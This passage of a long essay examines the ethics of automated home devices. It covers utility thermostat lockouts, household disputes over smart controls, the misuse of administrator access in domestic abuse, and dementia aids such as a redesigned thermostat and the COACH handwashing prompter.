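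Méndez and colleagues criticise utilities for treating all enrolled homes alike. They studied nine years of data from 1,263 Californian households with ecobee thermostats. Of these, 63.4% used only the factory schedules and seemed hardly to have revisited their settings since installation, even in 2020, when the pandemic changed how much time people spent at home. Another 29.5% added their own schedules, some to suit solar panels or peak prices. The researchers consider a third group, 3.2% of households, ideal for automated events because its members seem unlikely to override. These households let the indoor temperature vary widely and ran their heating and cooling very little. The researchers did not observe how any group behaved during events, and the sample leans towards larger homes and higher incomes.

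For the passive majority, they recommend new factory defaults and opt-out direct control by the utility, so that households take part unless they object. They estimate that changing the default could reach about 2.2 million Californian households, and say that enrolment would have to be transparent. But the best defence of what happened in Colorado is that customers had chosen to join, and combining opt-out enrolment with an emergency lock would remove that defence. People who have left a thermostat alone for nine years may well not read a notice about it.

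A less intrusive proposal is to tailor each event to the household. The 2021 override study suggests that utilities could use thermostat records to do this, and predicts that more events would succeed with less effect on comfort. For example, if ten homes each save a quarter of a kilowatt per degree of setback, and the utility raises all ten settings by 4 °F but three households override immediately, it saves 7 kilowatts. If it raises those three settings by only 2 °F and the households accept the change, it saves 8.5 kilowatts.

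If the utility uses past overrides to decide who can tolerate a larger setback, it will give the largest setbacks to people who never override, including anyone too ill to reach the thermostat. It could avoid this by letting households state their own limits, and by using overrides only to make a setback smaller. It would also have to stop treating frequent opt-outs as abuse, since they show where the standard setback is too large.

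### A second complaint, in August 2026

Almost four years after the first lockout, a Colorado woman, Kyri Baker, said that her thermostat would not go below 79 °F. It displayed a warning that she was "not allowed" to lower the setting because the regional grid was under stress. She told the television station KUSA that she wanted 75 °F so that her daughter could fall asleep, according to Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026). In a video described in The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* (2026), she said that joining the programme was voluntary, but asked for an easier way to opt out for households with infants or older people.

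The Daily Dot could not verify her account. Big 97.9 said she was in Saver's Switch, while KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) named AC Rewards. AC Rewards seems more likely, because it works through the thermostat, whereas Saver's Switch uses a device on the air conditioner. Neither Big 97.9 nor The Daily Dot established whether an official grid emergency was in force or how long the restriction lasted. Neither reported a reply from Xcel about her case or any change to the emergency rule since 2022. Big 97.9 cited an appeal from the company to set thermostats to 78 °F or higher, but Xcel Energy (2025) had issued it a year earlier, on 7 August 2025.

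On its enrolment page for AC Rewards that month, Xcel Energy told customers they could "opt out of any event, any time", with no exception for emergencies. If Baker was in AC Rewards and her account is accurate, that promise was false. If Xcel had dropped the lock since 2022, the warning on her thermostat is still unexplained. The payments for Colorado customers were the same as in 2022.

Such disputes may become more common. O'Connor reports that Xcel expects a shortage of generating capacity, partly because some of its power plants can produce less than before, and plans to cover some of the shortage through demand response.

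### One agreement for every hot day

Xcel's defence is stronger than many of the angry customers allowed. Joining AC Rewards was voluntary, and more than 98% of the company's Colorado customers stayed out. Those who joined were paid for a promise that matters most on the hottest days, when it is also hardest to keep. If everyone could withdraw on those days, the households that stayed in would endure the heat for those that left, and the utility might have to cut power altogether. In a rolling blackout, a frail neighbour who had never joined would lose all cooling and power for any medical equipment. A house with its thermostat locked at 79 °F still has air conditioning, and most healthy adults can get through an afternoon at that temperature with a fan.

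The lock served other people, so strictly speaking it was not paternalism. Its justification is closer to preventing harm to others, the only ground on which Mill allowed society to coerce a competent adult. That makes the lock easier to defend than a cap imposed for the resident's own good, but it doesn't settle how to divide the burden, since a kilowatt saved in an empty house helps the grid as much as one saved in a house with a sick baby.

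The first objection to the lock is that people consented only once, perhaps years earlier and on a cool spring day. Since then they may have had a child, fallen ill or taken in an elderly parent. Many probably expected a slightly warm living room, and nobody would have pictured 88 °F. The person who signed up also isn't always the one who gets hot. Talarico was in his partner's home, and Nunley denied that he had ever enrolled. Guests, lodgers and children haven't agreed to anything, and the $25 goes to whoever pays the bill.

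Heat is also more dangerous than Romine's description suggests. AARP, which represents older Americans, points out that many of them live alone or have conditions that make it harder to regulate body temperature. It cites the case of a 72-year-old woman in Arizona who died in 2018 after her electricity was shut off during a heat wave of 107 °F (42 °C). Arizona now bans disconnections in summer or when forecasts exceed 95 °F. Only 19 states and Washington, D.C., have rules against disconnection in extreme heat, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Policymakers and regulators must make utility services more affordable and end disconnections* (2026).

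A locked thermostat is far milder than a disconnection, and neither Denver7 nor 9NEWS reported that the 2022 event injured anyone. Still, a frail person in a house at 88 °F faces some of the danger that disconnection rules exist to prevent. Mozer could call a wrong guess trivial because the resident could correct it within seconds. During a lockout in a heat wave, the resident cannot correct the thermostat, so a setting that matters little on most days can affect their health.

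On balance, an agreement like this one is enough to let Xcel raise the temperature without asking each time. There should still be some way to override the change, because the person who needs the override may never have agreed, or may have agreed before the need arose.

### A ceiling, an exemption and an exit

A temperature ceiling would be the best protection against a house reaching 88 °F. BGR's *Utility Companies Want To Take Control Of Your Smart Thermostat* describes a Maryland programme in which users set a maximum temperature. A thermostat could enforce this limit itself, for example by ending the event once the home passed 82 °F, without sending anyone information about the household. This would protect people who are asleep or don't know that an event is under way. It would do little for a house whose air conditioner cannot keep up even at full power, and somebody there may need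 to move to a cooler place.

Medical exemptions would help people with a lasting condition that the utility knows about. Xcel already promises 72 hours' notice of wildfire shutoffs to customers who depend on electricity for medical needs (Denver7, 2026), so it must have some way of identifying them. It could exempt the same homes from any lock. But an exemption would miss a newborn or someone with a fever, as well as anyone who would rather not tell the utility about an illness.

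For those cases the thermostat needs a last-resort exit. Someone could hold down a button for ten seconds and confirm that a person in the house is at risk, without having to prove it. Some people would lie, but if 5% of the homes in the earlier example used the exit, the utility would lose about 1 of its 22 megawatts. It could withhold the annual $25 from people who used the exit repeatedly, although the threat of losing the money would affect poor households most. Other programmes have no lock. BGR notes that customers of Arizona Public Service can adjust their thermostats at any time, and EnergyHub (2026), which runs such schemes for utilities, publishes terms that let participants leave any event by adjusting the device.

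None of this would fix consent that was poorly informed. Xcel could ask households to renew their agreement each spring, on the thermostat as well as by email, and say plainly that an emergency might lock the setting. Under the Minnesota terms, it announces mandatory events by email, which may not reach whoever is at home. But it also texts customers to ask them to use less power on what it calls "Energy Action Days", according to Denver7's *Xcel Energy asks customers in Colorado to cut back power use*. Romine agreed in 2022 that the company should look for ways to communicate better. A text telling Bledsoe that Xcel was cycling her air conditioner, and when it would stop, could have saved her the $99.

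## Families who share one system: whose comfort counts

Some people affected by Xcel's lockout had never agreed to it, because someone else in their household had signed up. The same thing happens without a utility when one person sets up a thermostat, water heater or voice assistant that others in the home live with. *You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 21 families in Taiwan deal with this.

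### Air conditioning, hot water and bedtime

The study included 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12. During a home visit of about three hours, each family showed the researchers where it used energy and water. Parents drew floor plans, children drew the devices they used, and the researchers interviewed them separately. Parents and children then reconstructed a real dispute on a storyboard and designed a device that might have helped. Most of the families lived in northern Taiwan and had fairly high incomes. Only one parent took part in 19 of the families, so many accounts of marital disagreements come from just one spouse.

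Fifteen parents mentioned 27 °C as the recommended energy-saving setting for air conditioning. Angela (the names are pseudonyms) kept to it, and her children moved into their father's room, which he cooled to about 22 °C. In another family the father also wanted 22 °C, which the children sometimes found freezing. Their mother, Samantha, checked on them before bed and raised the setting to about 26 °C if they had wrapped themselves tightly in their blankets.

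Brandon, an engineer, capped the water heater at 42 °C because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. His wife, Ashley, found 42 °C cold, so in winter she raised the setting to 50 °C, and he turned it back down. She eventually gave in and got used to changing the setting before each shower. Both had the "right for the last word" over the heater, but that right doesn't help when two people keep using it to overrule each other.

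Ten fathers had scheduled the air conditioning in their children's bedrooms. Brandon set a schedule for his daughter Emma, but she fell asleep at a different time each night, so Ashley waited until Emma was asleep and started the automatic shut-off by hand. She often forgot, and the next morning Brandon would message her that the air conditioner was still running. The automation had given Ashley an extra job, and its failure to fit Emma's bedtime looked like Ashley's forgetfulness.

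In the Lee family, the Google Home voice assistant responded best to Henry, who was eight. He ranked his sister second, his father third and his mother, Megan, fourth. Megan confirmed that she asked Henry to repeat her commands when the assistant didn't respond to her. Henry said the family had set up only two voices, and he wanted it to recognise ten. His sister had noticed that it could also fail to respond to a hoarse voice, which would be a nuisance for someone ill in bed who wanted to turn up the heating.

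Nicole, another mother, asked whom a device should listen to when everyone wants to control it. "First, we have to agree," she said, on when to use the air conditioning, what temperature is comfortable and whether children should decide for their own rooms. Tyler, a father in the study who had linked his windows, fans and lights, took a different view. He said the best way was "no communication", because the devices could do the job. Nicole also laughed at the idea of a family meeting about saving energy. Her family settled such things through everyday reminders, so a device that needed a formal agreement before it could work might go unused for a long time.

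### 19, 21 and 25 degrees

A designer could try to avoid the argument by having the controller combine everyone's preferences. Suppose three people share a living room in winter and prefer 19, 21 and 25 °C. Three reasonable rules give three different settings:

| Rule | Setting | Gap for the person who prefers 19 °C | Gap for 21 °C | Gap for 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 21.7 °C | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
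| Take the median | 21 °C | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Minimise the largest gap | 22 °C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The average minimizes the total of the squared gaps, so it suits a designer who thinks one large discomfort is worse than several small ones. The median minimizes the total of the gaps themselves, which comes to 6 degrees, but it leaves one person 4 degrees too cold. The third rule minimizes the discomfort of whoever is worst off, but it doesn't take into account anyone between the two extremes. Each rule is best by its own measure, so choosing one is a value judgment about how to share discomfort.

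The rules also differ in how they respond to exaggeration. Under the average, the person who wants 25 °C can get it by claiming to want 35 °C. Under the third rule, claiming 31 °C is enough. The median stays at 21 °C for any claim above that. This makes it resistant to exaggeration, but someone with an urgent reason to be warmer can't raise it either.

Now suppose the third person is frail and becomes unwell below 23 °C. All three settings are too cold for her. The rules, like any formula that uses only preferred temperatures, would produce the same settings whether she needed the warmth for her health or simply liked wearing a T-shirt in January.

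A designer could give her preference more weight. The average reaches 23 °C if it counts three times as much as each of the others, but somebody has to decide that it should. A minimum of 23 °C in the rooms she uses would be easier to explain. It would override all three rules, and the person who prefers 19 °C would be 4 degrees too warm. That discomfort matters, though a healthy person can take off a sweater or sit in another room. Somebody would still have to find out about her need, since she might ask for 19 °C herself to keep the bill down.

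Many ordinary thermostats use a cruder rule, in which the last person to touch the dial sets the temperature. A thermostat that learns from dial turns may favour whoever turns it most often.

Melissa, one of the Taiwanese mothers, had a younger son who got cold and an older son who got hot easily. She avoided setting the air conditioning too low, gave the younger boy a thick blanket and the older one a thin blanket and a fan, and pointed the fan at the floor once he was asleep. The three rules assume that everyone has to share one temperature, whereas Melissa started from what each boy needed to sleep. In the winter example, the family would have much less to argue about if they heated the frail person's bedroom separately or bought her an electric blanket.

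### The work around the automation

Ashley's evenings fit a pattern in the earlier research that Chambers (2022) reviews in *Attuning smart home scripts to household and energy care*. Men do most of the installing and monitoring of smart home technology, often for pleasure. This takes time away from other chores and may leave women with more of the housework. Hong and colleagues similarly found that fathers more often configured devices, while mothers more often adjusted them when the devices no longer suited the family.

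Chambers's own study covers 36 promotional texts, including brochures, videos and market reports. Most of them overlooked housework, though a report by the electronics company LG asked people whether they wanted to reduce it. The brochures tended to associate men with control. One, under a heading about being in control of the front door, shows a man on a couch watching a woman on his phone. Advertising shows whom sellers picture in control, though it is poor evidence of how families live. Chambers wants companies to involve different kinds of households in design and to keep modifying products after people have installed them. In Emma's case, that might have led to an air conditioner that Ashley could set to turn off an hour after bedtime, whenever bedtime was.

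Families may have to do even more of this work when a child doesn't use a device as its designers expected. Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children*, interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 and analysed social media posts by other parents. When a smart speaker misunderstood one boy, his mother calmed him down, worked out what he had meant and how the speaker had probably interpreted it, and rephrased the question. In another home, a robot vacuum announced, "Master, master, I have no water." The daughter took the manufacturer's wording literally, thought the vacuum was thirsty, and poured a cup of water over it to help, which caused a short circuit.

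Xiang and colleagues argue that any assessment of a device should include this labour. A test that records only whether the speaker eventually gave the right answer would count the mother's work as the speaker's.

The mothers also had to decide when to overrule their children. One boy turned his back on a camera, covered it or demanded that his mother turn it off, and she sometimes did. Another mother insisted that her son wear a location watch when he went out, because he had little sense of danger near roads, but she generally didn't force him to wear it at home. Xiang and colleagues propose that when caregivers override a child's wishes about monitoring because of an immediate safety concern, the override should be "limited, visible, and reviewable".

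For example, a parent might turn a camera back on because a child is alone near a hot stove. A limited override would end after fifteen minutes or when the parent returned. A light would show the child that the camera was on, and a record would let the family discuss the override later. Review is the hardest part to get right, because a parent who reviews only their own decisions faces no real check, and an eight-year-old can't easily insist on one. The proposal comes from a small study that interviewed no children and did not test it. Still, the rule would be useful for other household devices. A cap on the hot water while a small child is in the bath would meet the rule if the cap ended with the bath and the control panel showed who had set it.

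### When the administrator is the threat

Connected devices usually have an administrator, often whoever installed them, who can typically add and remove users and change settings from anywhere. Heather, in the Taiwanese study, could change the air conditioning schedule only through her husband's phone. Tyler sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife couldn't use the voice assistant to turn on the lights in the morning. She thought the assistant was broken. Hong and colleagues do not describe either marriage as abusive, but Tyler's wife could hardly object to a decision she didn't know he had made.

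An abusive partner can use the same powers to frighten someone. In *‘I Feel Like We’re Really Behind the Game’*, Tanczer, Parkin and López-Neira report on interviews that researchers at University College London held between 2018 and 2020 with 34 people who worked in British support services, including charities and the police. Interviewees knew of abusers misusing Hive and Nest thermostats, and worried that someone who switched the heating or lights on and off remotely could make a partner doubt their own sanity. The abuser had often set up the devices and often legally owned them, and victims could find it very hard to remove the abuser's access after leaving. Abuse through smart home devices seemed rare at the time, and phones were the main tool.

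*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) describes 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, collected from interviews with 17 American advocates and three survivors. In one case, flickering lights kept the victim awake and changes in temperature raised the energy bill. One abuser changed the code on a smart lock to shut a partner out of the house. Another changed the code on a thermostat, and the resident regained control only after a judge asked for the code at a restraining order hearing. Amazon told a survivor that it could not unlink an estranged partner's account from the doorbell without that partner's password. These interviews show that a person can move out, or obey an order to leave, and still control the heating, but they can't show how common such abuse is.

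Alice Hutchings, in *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, explains that ordinary security measures don't help because they are designed to keep unauthorised people out, while in an abusive relationship "it is often the admin who is the threat". She adds that software can't infer intent, so tracking a child on the way to school looks the same as spying on a partner. Similarly, a command to turn off the heating at two in the morning is identical whether it comes from a thrifty resident or a vindictive ex-husband. Abusers also don't need special skills. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) asked people to explore how they could misuse household devices, and participants at every level of expertise concentrated on non-technical methods.

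### Limiting what one account can do

A thermostat could show who last changed the temperature and whether they did it remotely. One advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a woman who was sure her partner was harassing her through the thermostat but had no proof. A record would have helped her, provided the administrator couldn't delete it. But records can also help abusers. Some used alarm and garage door logs to learn when a partner left or came home. A safer record would list changes to the heating but not people's movements, and anyone in the house could read it on the thermostat.

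A manual control that no account can disable would let residents undo remote commands. It would have let Tyler's wife use the wall control, and it would have spared the woman whose thermostat code was changed a wait for a court hearing. It offers much less protection to someone who still lives with the abuser, because the abuser can walk over and turn the dial back.

Remote access could also expire, much as Hong and colleagues suggest household defaults should lapse unless people reaffirm them. If it ended every 30 days unless someone renewed it at the thermostat, a person who had moved out would lose control without the resident having to remove them. An abuser who notices a change may retaliate, and Privacy International's *Internet of Things provides new vector for domestic abuse* warns that even uninstalling devices can lead to violence. An automatic expiry is less likely to look like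 defiance. But the same rule would be dangerous for a door lock, because it could shut out someone who had fled while the abuser stayed in the house.

Manufacturers also need a way to transfer control of a device to the person who lives with it, such as accepting a court order in place of an ex-partner's password. Hutchings warns that technical fixes alone are like smoke detectors in a building without fire exits. Someone in danger may need a support worker's help to decide whether changing a setting is safe.

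### Old quarrels and new powers

One objection is that these devices only reflect existing conflicts. Abusive people controlled their partners long before smartphones. Tanczer and colleagues accept much of this, writing that the tactics are not very different from earlier forms of abuse. Brandon and Ashley, too, would still want different showers however the system was designed.

But the technology changes what a person can do in a conflict. Someone can now turn off a former partner's heating from another town, and a husband can disable a control without his wife realising. Hong and colleagues also point out that automation can make one person's preference look like a household decision and last as long as one. Melissa, for example, sometimes punished her sons for leaving lights on by forbidding them to use the lights at night, which scared them. A frightened boy can break that rule with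 an ordinary switch, but he couldn't if his mother had locked the lights through an app.

The Lee family's situation is even harder to explain as a reflection of an existing conflict. Nobody in the family had decided that an eight-year-old should have more control over the house than his mother. He had more control because of how well the software recognised each voice and how many voices the family had set up.

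Devices can also make disagreements easier to handle. Samantha's son Noah thought a robot's reminders would work better than his mother's "because it is not a person". Ashley sketched an app that would show how much electricity each appliance used. She and Brandon disagreed about why their bills were so high, and she suspected his many gadgets were partly to blame. The app would give them the same figures to argue from and leave the decisions to them.

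## A thermostat and a handwashing prompter for people with dementia

Brandon and Ashley disagreed about the water heater, but both understood its numbers. In the early 1990s, the designer Peter Zimmer was looking after his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease and could no longer understand the numbers on her thermostat. In *Alzheimer's Thermostat Design*, Zimmer (2016) explains why he locked the thermostat away from her and what he would rather have given her.

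### From 30 °C to 5 °C

His mother would feel chilly while watching television, get up and turn the dial a little to the right. A couple of minutes later she was still chilly, so she turned it again, and then again three minutes after that. After about 15 minutes the room reached 30 °C, the highest setting, and she was too hot. She then turned the dial down, sometimes all the way to 5 °C, which put her at risk of hypothermia.

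Each turn was a sensible response to how she felt, and the trouble came from the delay. Turning an ordinary thermostat further doesn't warm the room faster, but only raises the temperature at which the boiler stops. People without dementia get this wrong too, but they can look at the dial, see 30 and turn it back.

Zimmer put a clear plastic box over the thermostat. That ended the temperature extremes and the wasted fuel, but his mother did not like being locked out. He felt forced into the role of Nurse Ratched, who rules a psychiatric ward in Ken Kesey's *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*. The box also kept his mother from adjusting the heat when she was cold, which she could still do for herself.

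The thermostat he later imagined for her looks like the round Honeywell dial she had used since the 1960s, because she probably wouldn't recognise a plastic box with up and down buttons as a thermostat. Any turn to the right means "warmer" and any turn to the left means "cooler", whether she nudges the dial or spins it all the way round. The setting moves by 2 °C at a time, and the thermostat limits how high she can set it and how long it stays there. A relative could program it from across the continent, and it would call for help if the heating failed in winter.

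The essay describes an untested idea and leaves open some numbers that matter. Suppose the setting is 20 °C and she turns the dial three times in six minutes. If every turn counts, the setting goes to 26 °C, which is only a modest improvement. To filter out the repeats, the thermostat would have to ignore further turns until the room had time to warm up, perhaps for 20 minutes. But then someone who is very cold could turn the dial five times and raise the setting by only two degrees. Somebody also has to choose the maximum, and a relative who pays for the gas may choose a lower one than a doctor would.

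### Respect or deception

Zimmer calls this the Jeeves thermostat, after the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories who runs the life of his employer, Bertie Wooster, while Bertie remains "blissfully unaware". He also writes that with such a thermostat his mother "really is back in control", but it is not obvious that she could be both unaware and in control.

One answer is that the hidden limits respect her because they give her what she was asking for. She never read the numbers, so she was asking to be warmer, not for a room at 30 °C. A thermostat that makes the room a little warmer follows the spirit of her request, and Van Kleek and colleagues call this directive respect. The alternative in her house was a locked box. Her old thermostat also had limits, at 30 °C and 5 °C, and nobody would say that Honeywell had deceived her by leaving out 35 °C.

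The opposite answer is that the familiar shell deceives her, because it is meant to stop her noticing that the dial now works differently. The designer would be relying on her continued belief that a bigger turn brings more heat. She objected to the box when she could see it, but she can't object to a limit she doesn't know about. Bertie employs Jeeves and could dismiss him, but she would have no such power over the thermostat. Van Kleek and colleagues want care to give way to a person's ability to understand their own circumstances, and on her better days she might have understood hers quite well.

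The second answer is right that the concealment is objectionable, but the design would work without it. The dial works because turning it requires no understanding, and it would work just as well with a card beside it saying that each turn changes the heat by two degrees. Her son could tell her about the limits, and tell her again whenever she asked. She might forget, but nobody would have misled her. Early in the illness, he could also have asked what she wanted to happen once she could no longer read the dial. If she had agreed to the limits, they would have rested on her consent, though someone would still have to notice if she later disliked them.

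The purpose of each limit also matters. Keeping the setting well above 5 °C is soft paternalism, since she was trying to cool down and did not know she was risking hypothermia. An upper limit is harder to justify as being for her good if a relative sets it to suit their own comfort. Zimmer's design also turns the heating down overnight to save energy and money, which may be reasonable but is a different aim from protecting her. If she keeps turning the dial up after it has reached the maximum, she is probably cold. The thermostat should record those turns, and whoever chose the maximum should review them.

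### How COACH chooses a prompt

A thermostat can respond to a clumsy gesture by setting a sensible temperature, but if someone forgets the soap while washing their hands, a device can only help by getting them to use it. Researchers at the University of Toronto built COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting Activities in the Home) to do this for people with dementia. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands, and a recorded voice tells them the next step when they seem to need it. Without such a system, a caregiver usually has to stand there and prompt them, which strains the caregiver and can make the person feel angry and helpless, especially in a washroom.

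The computer cannot determine with certainty what is happening at the sink. A person whose hands are near the tap may have just turned on the water, or may have reached for the tap and forgotten why. Someone standing still may be stuck or just slow. The researchers therefore used a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a method for choosing actions when the true situation is uncertain. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) describes an early version.

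The program works from a long list of possible situations, each combining the step the person has reached, whether the water is on, and how responsive the person is to prompts. It gives each situation a probability and updates these probabilities, which engineers call a *belief state*, after every camera reading. In the model, the camera identifies the hands' position correctly 75% of the time and reports each of five wrong positions 5% of the time. If the hands are equally likely to be at the soap or at the tap and the camera reports soap, the probability that they are at the soap rises to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.05), or about 94%.

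The program can then do nothing, call the caregiver or give one of 18 prompts, which cover six tasks at three levels of detail. A general prompt might be "use the soap now", while a specific one mentions the pink bottle on the left. The model includes estimates of how the person will react to each action. The researchers assign points to the results, and the program chooses the action with the highest expected total, counting later points slightly less.

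Doing nothing is often the best choice. When the program estimates that someone probably responds slowly, it waits longer before repeating a prompt. A simpler version, which did not estimate responsiveness, repeated the prompt whether or not someone was slow to respond, and risked annoying slower people.

### What a prompt costs

The 2005 model used these points:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The person finishes washing their hands | +300 |
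| The person completes a step for the first time | +3 |
| General, moderate or specific prompt | −4, −5 or −7 |
| Calling the caregiver | −1000 |

Suppose a man has stopped with soap on his hands. He has a 70% chance of finishing on his own, and a general prompt would raise it to 80%. The prompt adds 0.10 × 300, or 30 points, and subtracts a penalty of 4, so the program should give it. (This leaves out the points for single steps and the option of waiting a few seconds.) With that penalty, the program should prompt whenever doing so raises his chance of finishing by more than 4 ÷ 300, or 1.3 percentage points, so he hears a voice at almost every hesitation. If the penalty were 40 points, a prompt would have to raise his chance by more than 13.3 percentage points, and the program would stay silent in this case. He would have more peace but a greater risk of being left with soapy hands.

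The penalty for calling a caregiver works in a similar way. The model assumes that a caregiver always gets the task finished, so if the penalty were 150 points, the program should call whenever the person's chance of finishing without help fell below 50%. At 1,000 points, a call is never worthwhile. Boger and colleagues chose that figure because they planned to show professional caregivers videos of an actor following either the program's prompts or a human's, and a call for help would have revealed which prompts came from the computer. The figure was reasonable for that test, but in a real washroom the program would never call for help, even when someone couldn't finish without it.

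Boger and colleagues write that researchers can build the model of people's behaviour from data, but that "rewards cannot" come from the same source. They based their reward values on earlier trials, brief talks with caregivers and comparisons of many versions of the program. Caregivers found it hard to assign a number to a prompt but often recognised a good pattern of prompting, so the researchers planned to adjust the values until the program behaved as caregivers thought it should. This is better than guessing, but the researchers would still be relying on caregivers, rather than the people being prompted, to judge how annoying a prompt is.

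The reason for penalizing prompts also changed. In 2005 the system penalized more detailed prompts more heavily because they took longer. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, describe a later version that does so because detailed prompts can make people feel less independent. The penalty is also larger if the person seems aware of what they are doing, and a second prompt in a row adds a further penalty. The paper describes these penalties only in words. Its researchers set them by hand too, and say that they should carefully draw such values from carers and users.

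### Six people at a sink

Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested the later version in a long-term care facility in Toronto. Six of the eight residents they recruited completed the study. They were five women and one man, aged 73 to 92, and five had moderate dementia and one severe. Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, first for two weeks with a caregiver's usual help, then for two weeks with COACH, and then repeated both phases. Their scores dropped when the researchers took COACH away, which would not have happened if they had simply been getting better with practice.

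For the five people with moderate dementia, the average number of handwashing steps completed without a caregiver's help rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5, an increase of 11%. Contacts with the caregiver about the task fell by about 60%. (One of the paper's tables gives 66%, but the participants' individual averages support the lower figure.) Two people hardly needed help to begin with. A woman of 92 went from about two contacts per wash to none, and the man went from about four to just over one. The woman with severe dementia completed slightly more steps but needed as much help as before.

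COACH gave 147 correct prompts and 152 mistaken ones. Only 30 of the correct prompts led the person to complete the step. Of those, 25 were given to the five people with moderate dementia, about one for every four washes. So few successful prompts seem unlikely to account for the whole improvement. Mihailidis and colleagues suggest that COACH's long pauses may have helped, since people sometimes carried on by themselves after a delay that most caregivers would have cut short.

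Contacts may also have fallen because the caregiver was out of the room. In the phases with COACH, she left the washroom, watched from the hallway, and came back only when COACH called her or she was worried. In the other phases, she stayed and prompted whenever she thought it necessary. Some of the fall would therefore have happened with any device, or with none. The study had no phase in which the caregiver waited outside with COACH switched off, so it cannot separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of leaving people alone for longer.

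More than a third of COACH's mistaken prompts told people to use the soap after they had finished washing. The researchers had designed its estimate to drift slowly from "washed" back to "not washed", so that it could recover if it had wrongly decided that someone was done. As a result, it told people who took a long time drying their hands to use the soap again. One woman often asked COACH what she had done, and then told it to shut up.

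Another woman, aged 89, regularly skipped the soap. In one session that Hoey and colleagues describe, she rinsed her hands and began to dry them, and after 31 seconds COACH prompted her to use the soap. When she didn't respond, it played a video prompt, and after about 70 seconds it called the caregiver, who pointed to the soap and got her to use it. Mihailidis and colleagues report that she often answered the soap prompt with "No thank you, I don't want to", which makes this sequence of prompts look less sensible. COACH had no microphone, so it could only register a refusal as a failure to respond, which led it to prompt in more detail and then call the caregiver.

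Caregivers may be right to encourage someone to use soap after a refusal, particularly before a meal. But they can also ask whether the soap stings or the water is too cold, and they can stop insisting for a day. The study's scores for this woman are also hard to reconcile with its other findings. They show her completing all five steps unaided in every session with COACH, but the study also reports that she obeyed only a human about the soap and still needed about two contacts per wash.

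The study also had only six participants, too few to show how well COACH would work in general. They sat in wheelchairs in a specially equipped washroom, with a hired caregiver nearby and a researcher running the system out of sight. Other people gave written consent on their behalf, so the participants' own words at the sink are some of the only evidence of whether they wanted the help.

### Prompting systems since COACH

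Mihailidis and colleagues planned to begin supervised trials in people's homes in 2009. Other groups applied similar ideas to different tasks. *The tool in the brain*, a 2014 review, describes TEBRA, which helps people with dementia brush their teeth, and CogWatch, then in development for tasks such as making tea.

Some effective systems are far simpler. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 review, covers experiments in which a Walkman played recorded instructions when a person reached for an object and broke a light beam. Audio prompts significantly improved people's ability to wash their hands, prepare breakfast or make coffee, and in one small group the early gains lasted six months. For some people, a well-timed recording may be enough, even if the system doesn't estimate how aware or responsive they are.

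*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) gives a language model one of four types of help to put into words. The prompt can only name the task, offer encouragement, ask a question such as "Is there anything missing?", or give an explicit instruction. The question is a useful addition because it leaves the person to work out the next step, which COACH's prompts always named.

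Researchers still have very little data on how people with dementia behave during such tasks, partly because recording them intrudes on their privacy. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Wang and Yuan, 2026) uses a language model to simulate the person with dementia, and 14 dementia-care experts rated its realism over 112 turns of conversation. A simulator like this spares people much of the clumsy early testing, but it is poor evidence of how heavily a system should weigh the burden of a prompt, because nobody in the simulation is actually annoyed or embarrassed.

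In March 2026, CrossSense won a British prize of £1 million for smart glasses with an AI assistant that helps people with dementia recognise objects and people during everyday activities. Alzheimer Europe says the glasses are for early-to-mid-stage dementia, and according to McIvor (2026), the prize money will help bring them to the public in early 2027. *Innovation by Design* (De Poli, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI task-guidance system from Portugal among the other finalists.

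### Changing the dial or prompting the person

Both designs are meant to leave a task with the person who has always done it. Zimmer's thermostat changes what the dial does, so that an old habit produces a safe result. His mother would have nothing new to learn, and nobody would tell her she had made a mistake. COACH leaves the sink as it was and tries to change what the person does there by interrupting them, sometimes wrongly.

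COACH is more open about it. People could hear its prompts and could ignore them, as they usually did. The thermostat's limits are silent, and she could not override them. Which approach is better depends on the task. Changing the device works where a simple gesture makes the person's aim obvious and a wrong guess does little harm, as with a request for a bit more heat. With handwashing, the person has to carry out the steps, so a device can do little more than prompt. A prompter also needs a camera or other sensors to follow the task, which many people would not want in their bathroom.

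Both are also better than the plastic box in a way that measuring safety alone would not show. The box prevented 30 °C and 5 °C at least as reliably as the new dial would, but with the dial, a woman who felt cold could still get up and do something about it.

### When the stove switches itself off

A safety device on a stove can come between a person and their cooking. A common type is a timer that cuts the power or gas after a set period. Others, often called stove guards, react to heat. A kitchen fire can kill the neighbours as well as the person cooking, so cutting off a stove, like Xcel's lockout, is partly a way to protect other people.

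Starkhammar and Nygård (2008), in *Using a timer device for the stove*, interviewed and observed nine older adults with memory problems or dementia who had received a stove timer, along with five relatives. Most felt safer with it, but they had scarcely taken part in choosing it and most often left professionals to adapt it. They then tried to work out for themselves how the timer behaved, and ran into unforeseen difficulties.

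*Fire risk and safety for people living with dementia at home* (James and Clark, 2025) reviews these difficulties across several studies. On average the devices switched the stove off after 30 minutes, so a stew that takes two hours would need three restarts. One person with dementia used an egg timer as a reminder to turn the stove back on, so a device meant to make up for poor memory had added a task to remember. Some devices blew fuses, and some people ate their meals cold because they could not restore the power. Others stopped using the stove because it no longer looked familiar, which supports Zimmer's decision to keep the old dial.

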